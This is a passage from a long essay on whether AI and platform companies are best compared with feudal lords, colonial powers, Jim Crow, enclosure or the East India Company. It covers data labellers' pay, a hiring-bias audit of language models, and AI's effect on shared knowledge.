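The best-known version of this argument is Evgeny Morozov's essay "Critique of Techno-Feudal Reason", which New Left Review published in 2022. Morozov, who writes about the politics of technology, blames the popularity of feudal language on too narrow a definition of capitalism. He associates it with Robert Brenner, the historian who compared peasants and lords after the Black Death. On Brenner's definition, capitalists don't need to use force, because workers have no land and must find an employer. Competition then makes employers cut costs and improve their machines. Lords, by contrast, took their peasants' grain by force. Someone who starts from this definition and sees a company growing rich on political favours, or on data it took without asking, will easily conclude that capitalism is ending.

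Morozov prefers the view of the sociologist Immanuel Wallerstein, who held that capitalism has always combined wage labour with plunder, especially of poorer countries. The cotton trade fits this view well, since Manchester's mills paid people wages to spin cotton that enslaved people had picked. If capitalism has always done both, taking things without paying is not a sign of feudalism.

Dean answered in New Left Review that Morozov makes capitalism look natural and permanent, because a definition broad enough to include plunder can't be used to tell when one system turns into another. Hochuli replies that capitalism still differs from feudalism in many ways, since most people depend on the market for their living, workers are legally free, and competition pushes owners to invest in labour-saving machines. That is a fair answer, and it gives supporters of the feudal thesis specific claims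 to disprove.

Brenner himself has moved some way towards the people Morozov criticises. He described the American bailouts during the Covid pandemic as a transfer of wealth to the rich by political means. In 2022 he and the sociologist Dylan Riley argued that a new "political capitalism" had arrived, which they still consider a form of capitalism. They argue that the world has more factories than it can profitably use, so an owner may gain more from a tax break, cheap credit or a privatised public asset than from building another factory.

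Hochuli, drawing on Tim Barker, objects that governments did all these things in the decades after the Second World War, when capitalism was at its healthiest. This shows that the methods are old, but owners may still rely on them more than they used to. The big technology companies are also an awkward case for Riley and Brenner, because they have invested so much of their own profit in new data centres.

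### Rent or profit

The economist Duncan Foley, whose work Durand uses, compared companies that make their money from information with the owner of a waterfall, who can charge for access to it without doing any work. Morozov questions the comparison because these companies do so much. Alphabet, Google's parent company, raised its spending on research and development from $16.6 billion in 2017 to $27.5 billion in 2020. Amazon spent $42.7 billion in 2020 and employed more than a million people.

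He also compares Google with the music service Spotify. Spotify spent about $10 billion on licences between 2006 and 2018, and was still losing money in 2020. Google does not pay most of the websites it lists, and its parent company, Alphabet, earned $41 billion that year. He argues that both companies produce a service, give some of it away, and sell advertisers access to the people who come for it. Google just pays less for the material it uses. AI developers have had the same advantage, because they trained their models on huge amounts of writing, most of which they did not pay for.

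Varoufakis replies that a search result is not a commodity, since nobody sells it to the user. He is right by Marx's definition, but commercial television also gave programmes away to sell viewers' attention, and he counts that as capitalism. Alexa may be more persuasive than television because it can converse with people, but that doesn't turn profit into rent.

Durand (2022), in *Scouting Capital's Frontiers*, makes a better case. He argues that people pay a platform mainly to reach everyone already on it. A Walmart supplier's stock, for example, is entered in Walmart's information system, and the data there determine the supplier's orders. Durand thinks a dominant platform's income is closer to a road toll or a lord's levy than to the price of a product.

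Hochuli considers the idea of platform rent a category mistake. A landlord collects money only for letting others use land that nobody made, whereas somebody had to build Amazon's warehouses and software. A company without serious rivals earns unusually high profits, which Marxists call superprofits, but these are still profits rather than rent. Jacobin's *It’s Not Neofeudalism, It’s Hypercapitalism* (2026) likewise describes Google and similar firms as building and running infrastructure that other companies use.

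In the kettle example, Amazon charges a commission of $40 and has $25 left after paying for storage and delivery. The $25 probably contains both profit and rent. Part of it pays for the website and a normal return on investment. The rest comes from controlling access to shoppers, and there is no good name for it under Hochuli's strict definition. But rent alone cannot make Amazon feudal, because capitalists have collected it since capitalism began, as Varoufakis himself says. Kohei Saito and Ryuji Sasaki, in *Rentier capitalism, technofascism and the destruction of the commons*, even call rentier capitalism the most advanced form of capitalism.

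Amazon also earns much of its profit from Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents computing power to other companies. Morozov counts this as ordinary business. Varoufakis replies that customers such as Uber and Airbnb use AWS to run their own platforms. But he also mentions other kinds of customers, since the roughly 2,000 companies hit by an AWS failure in 2025 included banks and the language-learning app Duolingo, which sells subscriptions. And supplying a platform doesn't make Amazon a landlord, just as selling electricity to a landlord doesn't make a power station one. The same applies to a developer that sells other businesses access to an AI model.

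### The company town

In American company towns of the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, a mining firm often owned both the houses and the shop. Many firms paid their workers in scrip, tokens that could be spent only at the company shop, where prices were high. A miner who quit could lose his home and his savings at once. Cars helped to end this system by letting miners live and shop elsewhere, as did laws requiring employers to pay wages in cash.

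Hochuli cites the company town against Dean's argument that under neofeudalism people must pay a fee to reach the market where they sell their labour. He also mentions migrants who pay recruitment agents thousands of dollars for gruelling jobs in places such as the Gulf states. Dean's best evidence is debt. In her reply to Morozov, she writes that unhappy traditional taxi drivers could change jobs, while many Uber drivers must keep driving to pay off the car. But employers in company towns often used debt to hold on to workers too.

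Henry Snow, another critic of Varoufakis, objects more simply that users can leave platforms and do so all the time. Varoufakis replies that Marxists should not be impressed by freedom on paper. Marx argued that wage workers' freedom hides a deeper lack of freedom, since they can quit any employer but cannot do without one. Varoufakis thinks the same is true of people who would lose a great deal by leaving a platform.

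He is right about the cost, but Marx was describing capitalism. A serf was not even legally free to leave, because his lord could fetch him back, so someone who may leave but cannot afford to is more like Marx's worker. The runaway serf was better off in one respect, as Hochuli notes, because he might still live off common land with a hoe or a bow, whereas a driver who gives up Uber has to find another app or another employer. The miner is a better comparison for both the driver and the seller, because his employer held him through housing, prices and debt without having any right to his person.

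### Poaching peasants

Varoufakis accepts that TikTok and Instagram fight fiercely over users, but he calls this rivalry rather than market competition. He says Toyota beat General Motors with lower prices and better cars, whereas platforms lock people in. He likens the platforms to medieval powers such as the Hanseatic League, a federation of trading towns that fought Danish kings for control of trade routes.

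Not all of his examples support his argument. He says lords poached one another's peasants by offering better terms, which sounds a lot like competition for labour. TikTok grew largely because people liked what it showed them, and when a service is free, companies compete mostly on quality.

MySpace was the most visited website in the United States in 2006, before Facebook displaced it, and Durand concedes that such threats force platforms to invest and innovate. But he argues that this investment gives them control, because each round adds users, data and data centres that a smaller firm cannot match. High costs can reduce the number of competitors to a handful without ending competition. As Morozov points out, a cost that shuts out a Berlin start-up may be affordable for SoftBank, a Japanese investor with a $100 billion fund.

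Profits have become more concentrated. Durand cites research on American companies in which profits at the 90th percentile rose from 2.1 times the median in the 1970s to more than six times the median by 2017. But Marx expected competition to end in concentration, so this trend fits his account of capitalism. Developing Economics' *Digital Lords or Capitalist Titans?* (2025) makes this point about the platforms, attributing their power to monopoly over data and essential infrastructure rather than to land or inherited rank.

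The market for AI models looks like ordinary capitalist competition even in Varoufakis's account. He expects developers to escape it by moving into cloud rents, but as Hochuli writes, "every capitalist is a monopolist in his dreams", so the wish to escape competition is nothing new.

### The Pentagon's eight suppliers

Dean believes public power is passing to private companies because they increasingly write and judge their own rules. Morozov objects that people who say this forget how much the American state did to create these companies. Silicon Valley grew on Cold War military spending, and Google's former chief executive, Eric Schmidt, later led a Pentagon advisory board. Dean can reply, with good reason, that a state that helps an industry may be strong or may be the industry's tool, and that the help alone is not enough to determine which.

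Sinha (2026), in *Progress for Whom?*, an article in an Indian communist weekly, reports that on 1 May the US Department of Defense finalised contracts with eight companies to run AI models on classified military networks. The department excluded Anthropic, which the Trump administration had blacklisted for insisting on safety limits. Sinha concludes that the technology will serve the war machine.

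The episode is also evidence on whether a government could replace an AI company that refused it, one of the points left unchecked in Kotkin's comparison with King John's barons. This government had eight other companies to choose from, and they did not unite with Anthropic as the barons had united against the king. But Anthropic did refuse, and nothing in Sinha's account suggests that the government took over the company or its models.

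Varoufakis thinks that the owners of technology companies are absorbing the state's powers. For example, he believes stablecoins, digital tokens tied to the dollar, will give the companies powers that only central banks used to have. Yet he notes that an American law, the Cloud Act, applies to data that American companies hold in Europe. It applies even to the European subsidiaries that Amazon has set up, which are run by EU citizens. In this case, a strong state is acting through its companies. Hochuli adds that technofeudalists often describe government and business growing together, which is nearly the opposite of the medieval scattering of power among many lords.

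Morozov grants that weaker states in Europe and Latin America may have lost power to American firms. But the feudal analogy poorly describes a government that depends on foreign companies backed by a foreign state. In *Beyond techno-feudalism*, Smyrnaios (2026) proposes the term "digital imperialism" instead.

### Shoppers who fetch their own groceries

Businesses were using their customers' unpaid work long before Instagram. When the first Piggly Wiggly grocery store opened in Memphis in 1916, shoppers fetched their own goods from the shelves, a job that clerks had done for them. The shop saved on wages and paid the shoppers nothing, though some of the saving may have reached them as lower prices.

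Varoufakis could reply with the distinction he draws between housework and unpaid work on platforms. Unpaid cooking and childcare have always helped employers by allowing workers to live on lower wages, but he thinks platforms are different because unpaid work now adds directly to the owner's capital. A user who writes a review makes Amazon more useful, whereas carrying a tin to the till does not improve a shop. This difference is real, but it did not begin with platforms. Since the 1990s, supermarkets have used loyalty cards to record what each customer buys, then used the records to decide what to stock and which customers to send offers to.

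It still does not make users serfs. A serf fed his family from his own plot and handed over grain they could have eaten. Someone who posts a holiday photograph still has it, and few people make a living from their posts. Varoufakis compares those who do, the influencers, with the sheriffs, vicars and jesters who lived well under feudalism.

He also calls influencers' work unproductive in Marx's sense, and illustrates this with an imaginary economy that produces only corn and gold. Corn feeds people and provides seed for the next crop, while gold is only for consumption, so he counts the miners' work as unproductive however hard it is. But the passage from Marx that he cites counts wage labour as productive if it earns a surplus for the employer. The miners in his example earn one, and so do Google's engineers on Morozov's account. This weakens the claim that cloud capital produces nothing.

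Platforms have far more power over the people they pay. *Digital despotism or platform capitalism?* (2026), an article in *Critical Sociology*, argues that platforms control food delivery riders through an "algorithmic factory". Marx wrote of the factory owner's despotism over his workers, and the article presents the app as an upgraded version of it. The comparison is apt, because a rider who follows an app's orders all day is much closer to a Manchester mill hand than to a peasant, whose lord usually let him farm as he liked.

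### Too much profit, too few outlets

Elliot Goodell Ugalde, a doctoral student at Queen's University in Canada, uses an older theory of monopoly to explain why companies are spending so much on AI. His article in the journal *Capital & Class*, *Beyond techno-feudalism* (2026), shares its main title with Smyrnaios's essay. The theory comes from *Monopoly Capital* (1966), in which the American Marxists Paul Baran and Paul Sweezy argued that giant companies avoid price wars and so make more profit than they can find good uses for. In their account, the economy stagnates unless something such as advertising or military spending absorbs the extra money.

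Goodell Ugalde argues that AI now absorbs money that owners must put somewhere. Much of the investment happens for this reason, not because production has been shown to need it. Some of the demand comes from wealthy people and large institutions, and from companies' efforts to sell more. The spending is heavily concentrated in one small part of the economy. Economists at S&P Global, quoted in Janata Weekly's *The Fetishism of AI*, attributed 80% of the growth in American private demand in the first half of 2025 to data centres and related technology.

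He also distinguishes the rate of profit from its mass, or total amount. Suppose a company spends $100 on machines and wages and makes a profit of $20, a rate of 20%. If it spends another $100 on AI and its profit rises to $30, the mass of profit has grown by half, but the rate has fallen to 15%. A boom can therefore look healthy while each dollar invested earns less. Goodell Ugalde expects the AI boom to end in write-offs and mergers that leave the surviving owners stronger, not in a new economic system. *Artificial Intelligence and the Limits of Accumulation* makes a related argument against technological determinism, treating AI as an investment shaped by existing classes and ways of making money.

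The theory that companies build data centres to invest spare profit is a simpler explanation than technofeudalism, since overinvestment has long been common under capitalism. It doesn't help much in judging whether AI is useful, though. Britain's railway boom of the 1840s ruined many investors but left a working railway network. The theory is also hard to refute, because almost any large investment could count as an outlet for spare profit.

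The spending is also a problem for Durand's argument. He says that feudalism can return only if owners retreat from production everywhere, not just in one country. When the Dutch Republic turned from industry to finance, feudalism did not come back, and Dutch money helped England to industrialise. Data centres are physical investment on a vast scale, so Durand's argument works only if they are equipment for taking a cut of other people's production. Some may be, but a data centre that helps an engineer to design a pump is part of production.

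### A fact or a word

Durand says the system will have changed once owners take more by appropriation, such as tolls on access, than by exploiting workers. Varoufakis similarly asks whether the economy still runs mainly on profit or now runs mainly on cloud rents, but neither has the figures to show whether the change has happened.

Better figures would settle only part of the dispute. If workers produced a surplus of $100 and platforms took $60 of it, that would cross Durand's line and be a remarkable change in who gets rich. But the workers would still live on wages, and the platforms would still collect their share through contracts, so capitalism would have changed without becoming feudal by Wickham's definition.

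The two sides are closer than their titles suggest. Varoufakis calls both words defensible and says that only aspects of feudalism have come back. Morozov finds the modest claim that some practices are being "refeudalised" clearer than the claim that a new feudalism has arrived. *Techno-feudalism or platform capitalism?* (2024) treats platform capitalism as a new "regime of accumulation", a period with its own way of producing and making profits, like the age of mass production before it. This description allows for a great deal of change without declaring capitalism over, and it seems the most accurate one available.

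The dispute persists for political reasons. A Marxist economist told Varoufakis privately that he could not give up the hope of overthrowing capitalism: "If capital did that without us, what's our purpose in life?" The geographer Geoff Mann, whom Varoufakis also quotes, objects that the thesis excuses capitalists, since nobody can blame present misery on a system that no longer exists. Hochuli worries that attacking rent makes ordinary profit look fairly earned.

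Durand answers such fears with Pascal's wager, the argument that believers lose nothing if God does not exist. If technofeudalism turns out to be wrong, he says, the old criticism of capitalism will still be available. But the wager carries some risk, because the term "technofeudalism" affects whom people choose as allies. Varoufakis wants workers to join forces with unpaid users and with some of the small business owners whom the platforms are ruining. Delamangue, in *Mélenchon and Technofeudalism*, objects that in France such thinking leads to calls for national unity. The International Socialist Organisation's *Rival Ideas* (2026) proposes relying on workers alone, who could refuse to transport equipment for data centres, connect the centres to the grid or maintain them.

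Varoufakis would see the kettle company's owner as Amazon's vassal and a possible ally, while the International Socialist Organisation would see the owner as one more capitalist. If Amazon halved its commission, the owner would make $20 more on every kettle, but the workers would still get $25.

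## Comparisons with colonies, segregation, enclosure and trading companies

The dispute over feudalism and capitalism is mostly about who takes a share of whose sales. It largely leaves out people who label training data for AI models and people whose job applications a model scores. Writers more concerned with these people, or with shared knowledge and public power, have drawn comparisons with colonies, racial segregation, the fencing of common land and the East India Company. Under Mary Hesse's rule for analogies, each of these comparisons is weak unless the similarities include whatever produced the outcome in the past case.

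### Terms that nobody could read

In 1513, Spanish officials drew up the *Requerimiento*, a statement for conquistadors to read aloud to the peoples of the Americas. It told them to accept the rule of the Spanish Crown and the Church, or face war and enslavement. The conquistadors read it in Spanish, which the listeners did not understand. Sixty years later, Spain's viceroy in Peru made Andean villages send a seventh of their adult men, in rotation, to work in silver and mercury mines, mainly at Potosí.

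Nick Couldry and Ulises Mejias, who study media and communication, compare the *Requerimiento* with the terms of service that people accept online without reading. In *The Costs of Connection* (2019), they call the present system data colonialism. According to HIIG, a Berlin research institute, the parallels Couldry draws include companies appropriating information about people's lives as a resource, reshaping social relations to produce more of it, and keeping most of the value. AI developers fit this description fairly well, since they trained their models on what billions of people had written and posted.

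Mejias conceded to Anri van der Spuy, who interviewed him for the London School of Economics during the Covid pandemic, that data colonialism involves no brutal physical violence and no racialised slavery. But he said it has the same historical function as the older colonialism, which is to dispossess people.

This concession leaves out the force that made the old system work. Men went to Potosí because Spain had conquered their country and punished villages that sent nobody, whereas someone who refuses the terms of service loses an account. Dispossession is also too broad a criterion to identify a colony, since English landowners dispossessed English cottagers by fencing the commons, without conquering anybody.

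The historian Quinn Slobodian raises further objections in The Ideas Letter's *Digital Bandung*. People under colonial rule could hardly miss it, but most users don't know that companies harvest their data until somebody tells them. Users also enjoy their phones, and more than half of Americans own shares in the technology companies, directly or through their pensions. He suggests that users are less like a conquered people than like creoles, whom an empire partly exploited and partly benefited.

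The point about shares is weaker than it sounds, because the richest tenth of American households own nearly nine-tenths of the shares that households hold. The point also applies only to rich countries. Slobodian accepts that the word "empire" can rouse people, but thinks it adds little to the analysis of corporate power.

Much of the confusion comes from disagreement about who has been colonised. *Colonialismo digital* (García Domínguez and Ortiz de Zárate Alcarazo, July 2026), a Spanish review of 51 academic studies, finds three answers. Some scholars mean users everywhere. Others mean states and institutions that depend on foreign technology companies, so even Spain, a former imperial power, could become a digital colony. A third group means the countries that Europeans colonised, and studies how digital technology continues their subordination.

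The review recommends reserving "colonialism" for the third use and calling the first "data extractivism". This seems right, because a teenager in Madrid who accepts Instagram's terms has little in common with a miner at Potosí. Critics cited in the review complain that such parallels trivialise colonial violence and leave out race. The review also points out that physical violence persists in the digital economy, since some of the mines that supply its minerals use forced labour.

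### The people who label the data

Karen Hao, the journalist who wrote *Empire of AI* (2025), compares AI companies to empires partly because of how they use labor. IE University's *How AI Companies Became Empires* reports that she regards the parallel as structural, because AI companies use poorly paid workers to label and moderate data while the wealth accumulates in a few companies and countries.

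AI models learn partly from examples that people have labelled. A worker might draw a box around every cyclist in a street scene, or choose the better of two chatbot answers. Workers also read descriptions of abuse and sort them by type, so that a model can learn to recognise such material. Content moderators do similar work for social media, and their decisions become training data for automatic filters.

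*How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI* (2026) reports a survey of 134 such workers in Kenya from December 2025. The most common pay was $200 to $300 a month, compared with a national average of $540. About half worked 40 to 60 hours a week. Two-thirds had seen graphic content at work, and 60 of them saw it every day. People who saw more of it did not earn more, even among workers with similar hours and experience. More than half said they had worked directly for a large technology company, most often OpenAI.

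The survey went out through a messaging channel organised by a data workers' collective, so it probably reached a larger share of dissatisfied workers than a random sample would have. But its results are consistent with other evidence. Pidoux, Tighanimine and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Data Labour Supply Chain in Africa*, found 17 major outsourcing firms operating in 43 of Africa's 55 countries, mostly for North American and European clients. The 81 workers who answered their questionnaire described short contracts, low wages and routine overwork. Five of the eight researchers used to do this work themselves and belong to the steering committee of the African Content Moderators Union, so they have both inside knowledge and a stake in the findings.

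Pidoux and colleagues note that firms choose sites for data work partly for cheap labour and partly because of old, often colonial ties between countries. French companies, for example, send data work to Madagascar, where many educated people speak French because France ruled the island until 1960. Kenya's use of English also comes from colonial rule.

In a chapter introduced by Tubaro (2026) in *Digital Labour in a Turbulent Era*, Julian Posada argues that platforms maintain a worldwide system of accumulation and exploitation that began in colonial times. Venezuela, one of the best-known sources of online data work, fits this argument less well. Venezuelans took up the work during an economic collapse to earn hard currency without emigrating, and they did not need an old imperial tie to the companies that use it.

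Data work is also poorly paid outside the former colonies of the global South. Communications Workers of America's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* describes workers in the United States who rate AI output for low wages, wait unpaid for tasks and train in their own time. This suggests that workers' weak bargaining power explains much of this treatment, and that colonial history helps explain why so many of these workers live in certain countries and speak the client's language.

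Workers can also leave, unlike the men drafted to Potosí. Tubaro notes that where jobs are scarce, people often consider digital labour better than the informal work available locally. But she adds that the pay may not cover their living costs, leaving relatives and neighbours to subsidise a foreign company's labour. According to Pidoux and colleagues, the workers who protest want recognition for their skills and better conditions, and do not object to the work itself. Koebler (2026) reports in *'AI Is African Intelligence'* that some workers in Kenya have formed a Data Labelers Association.

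Mejias proposed a very different remedy, in which poorer countries could treat data as a national resource and tax companies such as Facebook and Google for using it. He rejected paying each user because companies would still take the data and users would get only a few pennies. A data tax might pay for schools in Nairobi, but it would not give moderators there longer contracts.

### The New Jim Code

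Jim Crow was the system of racial segregation in the American South from the late nineteenth century to the 1960s. Much of it was written law. In 1890, Louisiana ordered railways to provide separate carriages for Black and white passengers. In *Race After Technology* (2019), the Princeton sociologist Ruha Benjamin uses the term "New Jim Code", a play on Jim Crow and computer code. It refers to new technology that reproduces existing inequalities while seeming more objective than the openly racist systems of the past.

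The clearest example of how this can happen without anyone intending it is a program American hospitals used to decide which patients should get extra care. The program did not use race. It predicted how much each patient would cost and used that as a measure of need. Because Black patients had received less care than equally sick white patients, they had cost less, so the program ranked them as healthier than they were. Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues showed in 2019 that correcting this would raise the share of Black patients among those selected for extra help from about 18% to 47%.

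Anyone could read Louisiana's law, but researchers have to test a language model to find out whether it marks some people down, because it contains no written rule telling it to. In 2025, Jiafu An and three colleagues published such a test in *PNAS Nexus*. They asked five models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta to score about 361,000 invented CVs for entry-level jobs, each with a randomly assigned name that suggested a Black or white man or woman. With so many CVs, the groups had practically the same education and experience on average, so any consistent gap in scores had to come from the names.

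The models gave women higher scores than comparable men, and many gave Black men lower scores. If an employer hired everyone above a certain score, these gaps would change equally qualified candidates' chances of being hired by about one to three percentage points.

This is close to the bias of American employers. Patrick Kline, Evan Rose and Christopher Walters sent about 83,000 fake applications to large companies and found in 2022 that a distinctively Black name lowered the chance of a reply by 2.1 percentage points. The similar numbers are consistent with Benjamin's claim that software reproduces existing inequality, though a reply and a score are different outcomes. But a penalty that falls mainly on Black men while women gain does not look much like Jim Crow, which also put Black women below white women.

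The audit also tested general-purpose models that were on sale in 2024, using the researchers' own instructions. Later models, or a commercial hiring product whose results a recruiter checks, may behave differently.

Jim Crow also used much harsher means than a lower score. Police and courts enforced it, and white mobs murdered thousands of people in the South. Its supporters defended it openly and intended it to keep Black people out, even when a law's wording was neutral. In 1898 Louisiana required voters to pass a literacy or property test, but exempted men whose fathers or grandfathers had been able to vote before 1867, when hardly any Black men could. The number of registered Black voters fell from about 130,000 in 1896 to about 5,000 in 1900.

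Louisiana's legislators chose the date 1867 to keep Black men from voting. The hospital program's designers chose cost because it was easy to measure, and they could replace it once they knew its effect. Intention therefore affects how easily a rule can change. It matters less to the person the rule shuts out, and American law partly recognises this. In 1971 the Supreme Court ruled that an employer may not use a requirement that disproportionately excludes Black applicants and has nothing to do with the job, whatever the employer intended. The segregation comparison makes that ruling especially important, because it can be applied to a model's decisions without proof of intent. In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to make enforcing such rules as low a priority as possible.

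A biased model could do more harm than an equally biased recruiter if many employers used it. Kline and colleagues found that the most biased fifth of companies accounted for nearly half of the replies that Black applicants lost, so an applicant could do better by trying other companies. Trying other companies may not help if they use the same model.

Pidoux and colleagues apply another segregation comparison to the moderators, "digital apartheid", a phrase they take from the AI security researcher El-Mahdi El-Mhamdi. African moderators spend their days removing harmful posts for English-speaking markets abroad, while platforms spend little on moderation in many African languages, even where posts have incited mass killing. The contrast is shocking, but South African apartheid classified everyone by race in law, and no law classifies users this way. A company can leave a very similar gap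 by spending money where its advertisers are.

### The cottager's cow

Before enclosure, a village in the English Midlands might have had three huge open fields, where each farmer worked scattered strips, and a stretch of common pasture. A local lord usually owned the common, but many villagers had the right to graze animals or gather firewood there. From the middle of the eighteenth century, landowners mostly enclosed such villages by private Act of Parliament. Those who held most of the land petitioned for an Act, which appointed commissioners to survey the village, judge everyone's claims, and give each recognised owner one compact plot in place of the old strips and rights. The owners then had to pay for hedges and fences.

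Under enclosure, a cottager with a recognised right to graze one cow might sell up because the plot he received was too small to feed it and he had to pay to hedge it. A cottager who had grazed a cow by custom, without a right the commissioners accepted, received nothing. The economic historian Jane Humphries estimated in 1990 that a good cow could bring in almost half as much as a farm labourer earned, so losing it was a disaster for a poor family.

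The economist Leander Heldring and two colleagues found in 2022 that the enclosure Acts led to both higher crop yields and more unequal landholding.

In *AI and The Enclosure of the Scientific Commons* (October 2026), the astronomer P. K. G. Williams argues that AI could do to shared knowledge something like what enclosure did to common land. Williams describes the scientific literature, Wikipedia and free software as commons that no one owns and that contributors maintain for very little reward. AI developers copied this material and trained private models on it. They hope to earn trillions of dollars, while payments to the people who wrote it are in the low billions, mainly the roughly $1.5 billion Anthropic agreed to pay in a case about books.

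Williams argues that most of a model's value comes from the commons, citing research which found that training text would be a model's largest cost if developers had to pay for it. But the cost of replacing the text doesn't measure how much value it adds. Williams also writes that the companies all reuse the same basic collections of public text. If so, the differences between their models must come largely from work done inside the companies.

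Enclosure stopped English commoners from using the fenced fields, whereas a paper remains available to readers after a model has trained on it. Economists call information non-rivalrous because one person's use leaves just as much for everyone else. Williams accepts this and grants that, in a narrow sense, AI leaves the existing commons untouched. He adds that AI gives something back, including important mathematical results. This weakens the comparison under Hesse's rule, because cottagers became poor by losing access to the pasture, and AI training causes no such loss.

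Williams answers that enclosure also destroyed a way of life, and that AI threatens the people who maintain the knowledge commons. Volunteers and editors have to check every contribution, and AI lets anyone send them plausible rubbish in bulk. Wikipedia has banned nearly all contributions written with language models. Maintainers of free software receive large amounts of useless code, and one study counted more than ten thousand untrustworthy biomedical articles published in 2025.

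This is a real loss because editors' time, like grazing land, is limited. But it resembles overgrazing more than enclosure. In 1968 the biologist Garrett Hardin argued that herders will ruin shared land because each gains by adding one more animal. He called this the tragedy of the commons. It describes a journal overwhelmed by AI-written articles fairly well, though Williams dismisses it as a poor account of what happened in England. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom showed that communities can prevent overuse if they control who enters and make their own rules, as Wikipedia did with its ban.

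Better evidence for enclosure comes from Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer questions in public. In 2024 Maria del Rio-Chanona and colleagues compared it with similar Russian and Chinese sites, whose users had little access to ChatGPT, and with mathematics forums, where early ChatGPT was not much help. Within six months of ChatGPT's release, activity on Stack Overflow had fallen by about a quarter relative to the others. When a programmer asks a chatbot instead, the answer helps only that programmer, while the chatbot's developer may keep the conversation. Old answers on the site remain free, but people add fewer new ones. This is closer to enclosure than training is, because knowledge that people would have shared stays private.

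The comparison with enclosure also casts doubt on a popular remedy, which is for writers to demand stronger copyright so that developers have to pay for whatever they copy. In 2003 the legal scholar James Boyle called the expansion of copyright and patents a "second enclosure movement" because it turned shared ideas into private property. The free-software movement instead used licences that let anyone use a program but require them to share any modified version they distribute on the same terms. Under a similar rule for AI, developers would have to publish models trained on the commons. Some already release open-weight models.

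### A merchant with an army

In 1600, Elizabeth I gave a group of London merchants a monopoly of English trade east of the Cape of Good Hope. For a century and a half, their East India Company mainly bought spices and cloth, operating from fortified trading posts. In 1756 the nawab (ruler) of Bengal seized its post at Calcutta. The Company's commander, Robert Clive, retook the town, plotted with bankers and one of the nawab's generals, and defeated the nawab at Plassey in 1757. In 1765, after the Company had won another victory, the Mughal emperor granted it the right to collect taxes in Bengal, Bihar and Orissa. About 20 million people lived there, according to an essay by the political scientist Allison Stanger quoted in (Roughly) Daily.

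The Company had shipped silver to India to pay for cloth, but now it used Bengal's taxes to buy the cloth and to pay soldiers who conquered more land to tax. By 1803 its army had about 200,000 men, roughly twice as many as Britain's, as the historian William Dalrymple writes in DT Next's *How the World's Most Powerful Company Was Dismantled*, an essay first published in The New York Times in August 2026. The Company also minted coins, made treaties and ran its own courts.

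About 40% of members of Parliament owned shares in the Company, which gave them a reason to be lenient with it. But in 1772, after a famine that killed perhaps a fifth of Bengal's people, the Company ran out of money and asked for help. Parliament lent it £1.4 million the next year. In return, the Regulating Act gave the government some say over how the Company ruled. An Act of 1784 set up a government board to supervise its political decisions. Edmund Burke led the impeachment of Warren Hastings, the Company's former governor general, but the trial lasted from 1788 to 1795 and ended in an acquittal.

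Dalrymple concludes that only robust legislation could tame the Company, and that this took until 1858, when the Crown took over its territories and army after a huge uprising in India. This makes the Company's end sound more sudden than it was. Its charter came up for renewal every twenty years, and Parliament used the renewals to ask for more concessions. Parliament opened most of the trade with India to other merchants in 1813 and closed down the Company's trading business in 1833. By the time of the uprising, the Company was in effect a contractor that governed India under supervision.

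Stanger and Dalrymple both compare today's technology companies with the East India Company. The Berkman Klein Center's *AI Raj* (2025) summarises Stanger's argument that AI companies are repeating the Company's gradual takeover much faster. She points to how the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), led by Elon Musk, spread through American public life. DOGE is an awkward example because Musk's power came from the president, who could withdraw it.

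Dalrymple's best evidence comes from the war in Ukraine, where the Ukrainian army relied on Musk's Starlink satellites. In 2022 Musk declined to enable coverage near occupied Crimea, reportedly thwarting a Ukrainian naval drone attack. A private owner thus influenced a military operation based on his own judgement of the risks. Starlink is not an AI model, but an army that relied on one developer's model to choose targets could face the same problem.

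AI companies lack the cycle of tax and conquest. Dalrymple acknowledges that they have no standing armies and have conquered no territory. Their money comes from customers and investors, who can stop paying, as Bengali farmers could not. There is also more than one AI company. A column in ThePrint counters that the companies' valuations make sense only if one of them ends up with a monopoly, and that until then rivalry could intensify the struggle for power. That is possible, but rivals also give governments other suppliers, as the Pentagon had when it excluded Anthropic.

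Dalrymple's own account of the dispute between Anthropic and the Defense Department is the best counter-example to his comparison. Anthropic had refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons, and it sued after the department labelled it a supply-chain risk. A company that needs a court to protect it from the government has far less power than the East India Company had when it ruled Bengal. Dalrymple also notes that Parliament intervened in 1773 to restrain a company's violence, whereas the Trump administration intervened to remove a company's limits on violence.

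Joshua Ehrlich, a historian of the East India Company, thinks the usual comparison with technology companies goes too far. In Ehrlich and Venkat's interview in *CASI Deep Dive*, he describes the Company as a company-state, a kind of body found in the early modern period, and declines to call it the Google of its time. He is more interested in how it justified itself. Under Hastings, it paid Indian and European scholars and founded a college in Calcutta, because a trading company that ruled millions badly needed to look legitimate. Ehrlich found that critics did better when they held the Company to its promises than when they denied that it could ever keep them.

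His advice seems useful for AI developers, since they also promise to benefit humanity. But according to Dalrymple, OpenAI has dropped its ban on military work, and Google has dropped its pledge not to build AI for weapons. Promises restrain a company only if breaking them has consequences, and Parliament could punish the Company by refusing to renew its charter. AI developers have no such charter, although legislators could regulate them through ordinary law at any time.

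### Four victims of one hiring model

Each of these comparisons draws attention to a different victim of the same technology. For example, a hypothetical model screens job applications and gives a Black applicant in Chicago a slightly lower score than an equally qualified white one. Its developer trained it on Wikipedia and scientific papers, paid an outsourcing firm in Nairobi to have people rate the model's answers, and also sells a version to the army.

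| Comparison | Victim | Wrong | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colonies | The rater in Nairobi, and her country | A foreign company takes data and cheap labour and keeps the gains | A tax on data, national control over technology, or stronger unions |
| Segregation | The applicant in Chicago | The model ranks him lower because of his race | Audits and anti-discrimination law |
| Enclosure | Wikipedia's editors and readers | Private owners profit from shared knowledge and weaken the community that maintains it | Sharing rules for models, and limits on AI contributions |
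| Trading companies | Citizens at home and people abroad whom the company's decisions affect | A private firm exercises powers that belong to a government | Legislation, or a public takeover |

Fixing one of these wrongs can leave the others in place. For example, the developer could double the rater's pay without changing the applicant's score, or correct the score without reducing the junk that Wikipedia's editors have to remove.

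The remedies can also conflict. Mejias's tax treats data as the property of a nation, while Williams wants knowledge to belong to nobody. Putting the company under government control would satisfy people who worry about a private firm with public powers, but it might not help the rater in Nairobi. The Crown took control of Britain's richest colony from the East India Company in 1858, but Indians still paid taxes to a government they had not chosen.

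## The case that AI has no historical precedent

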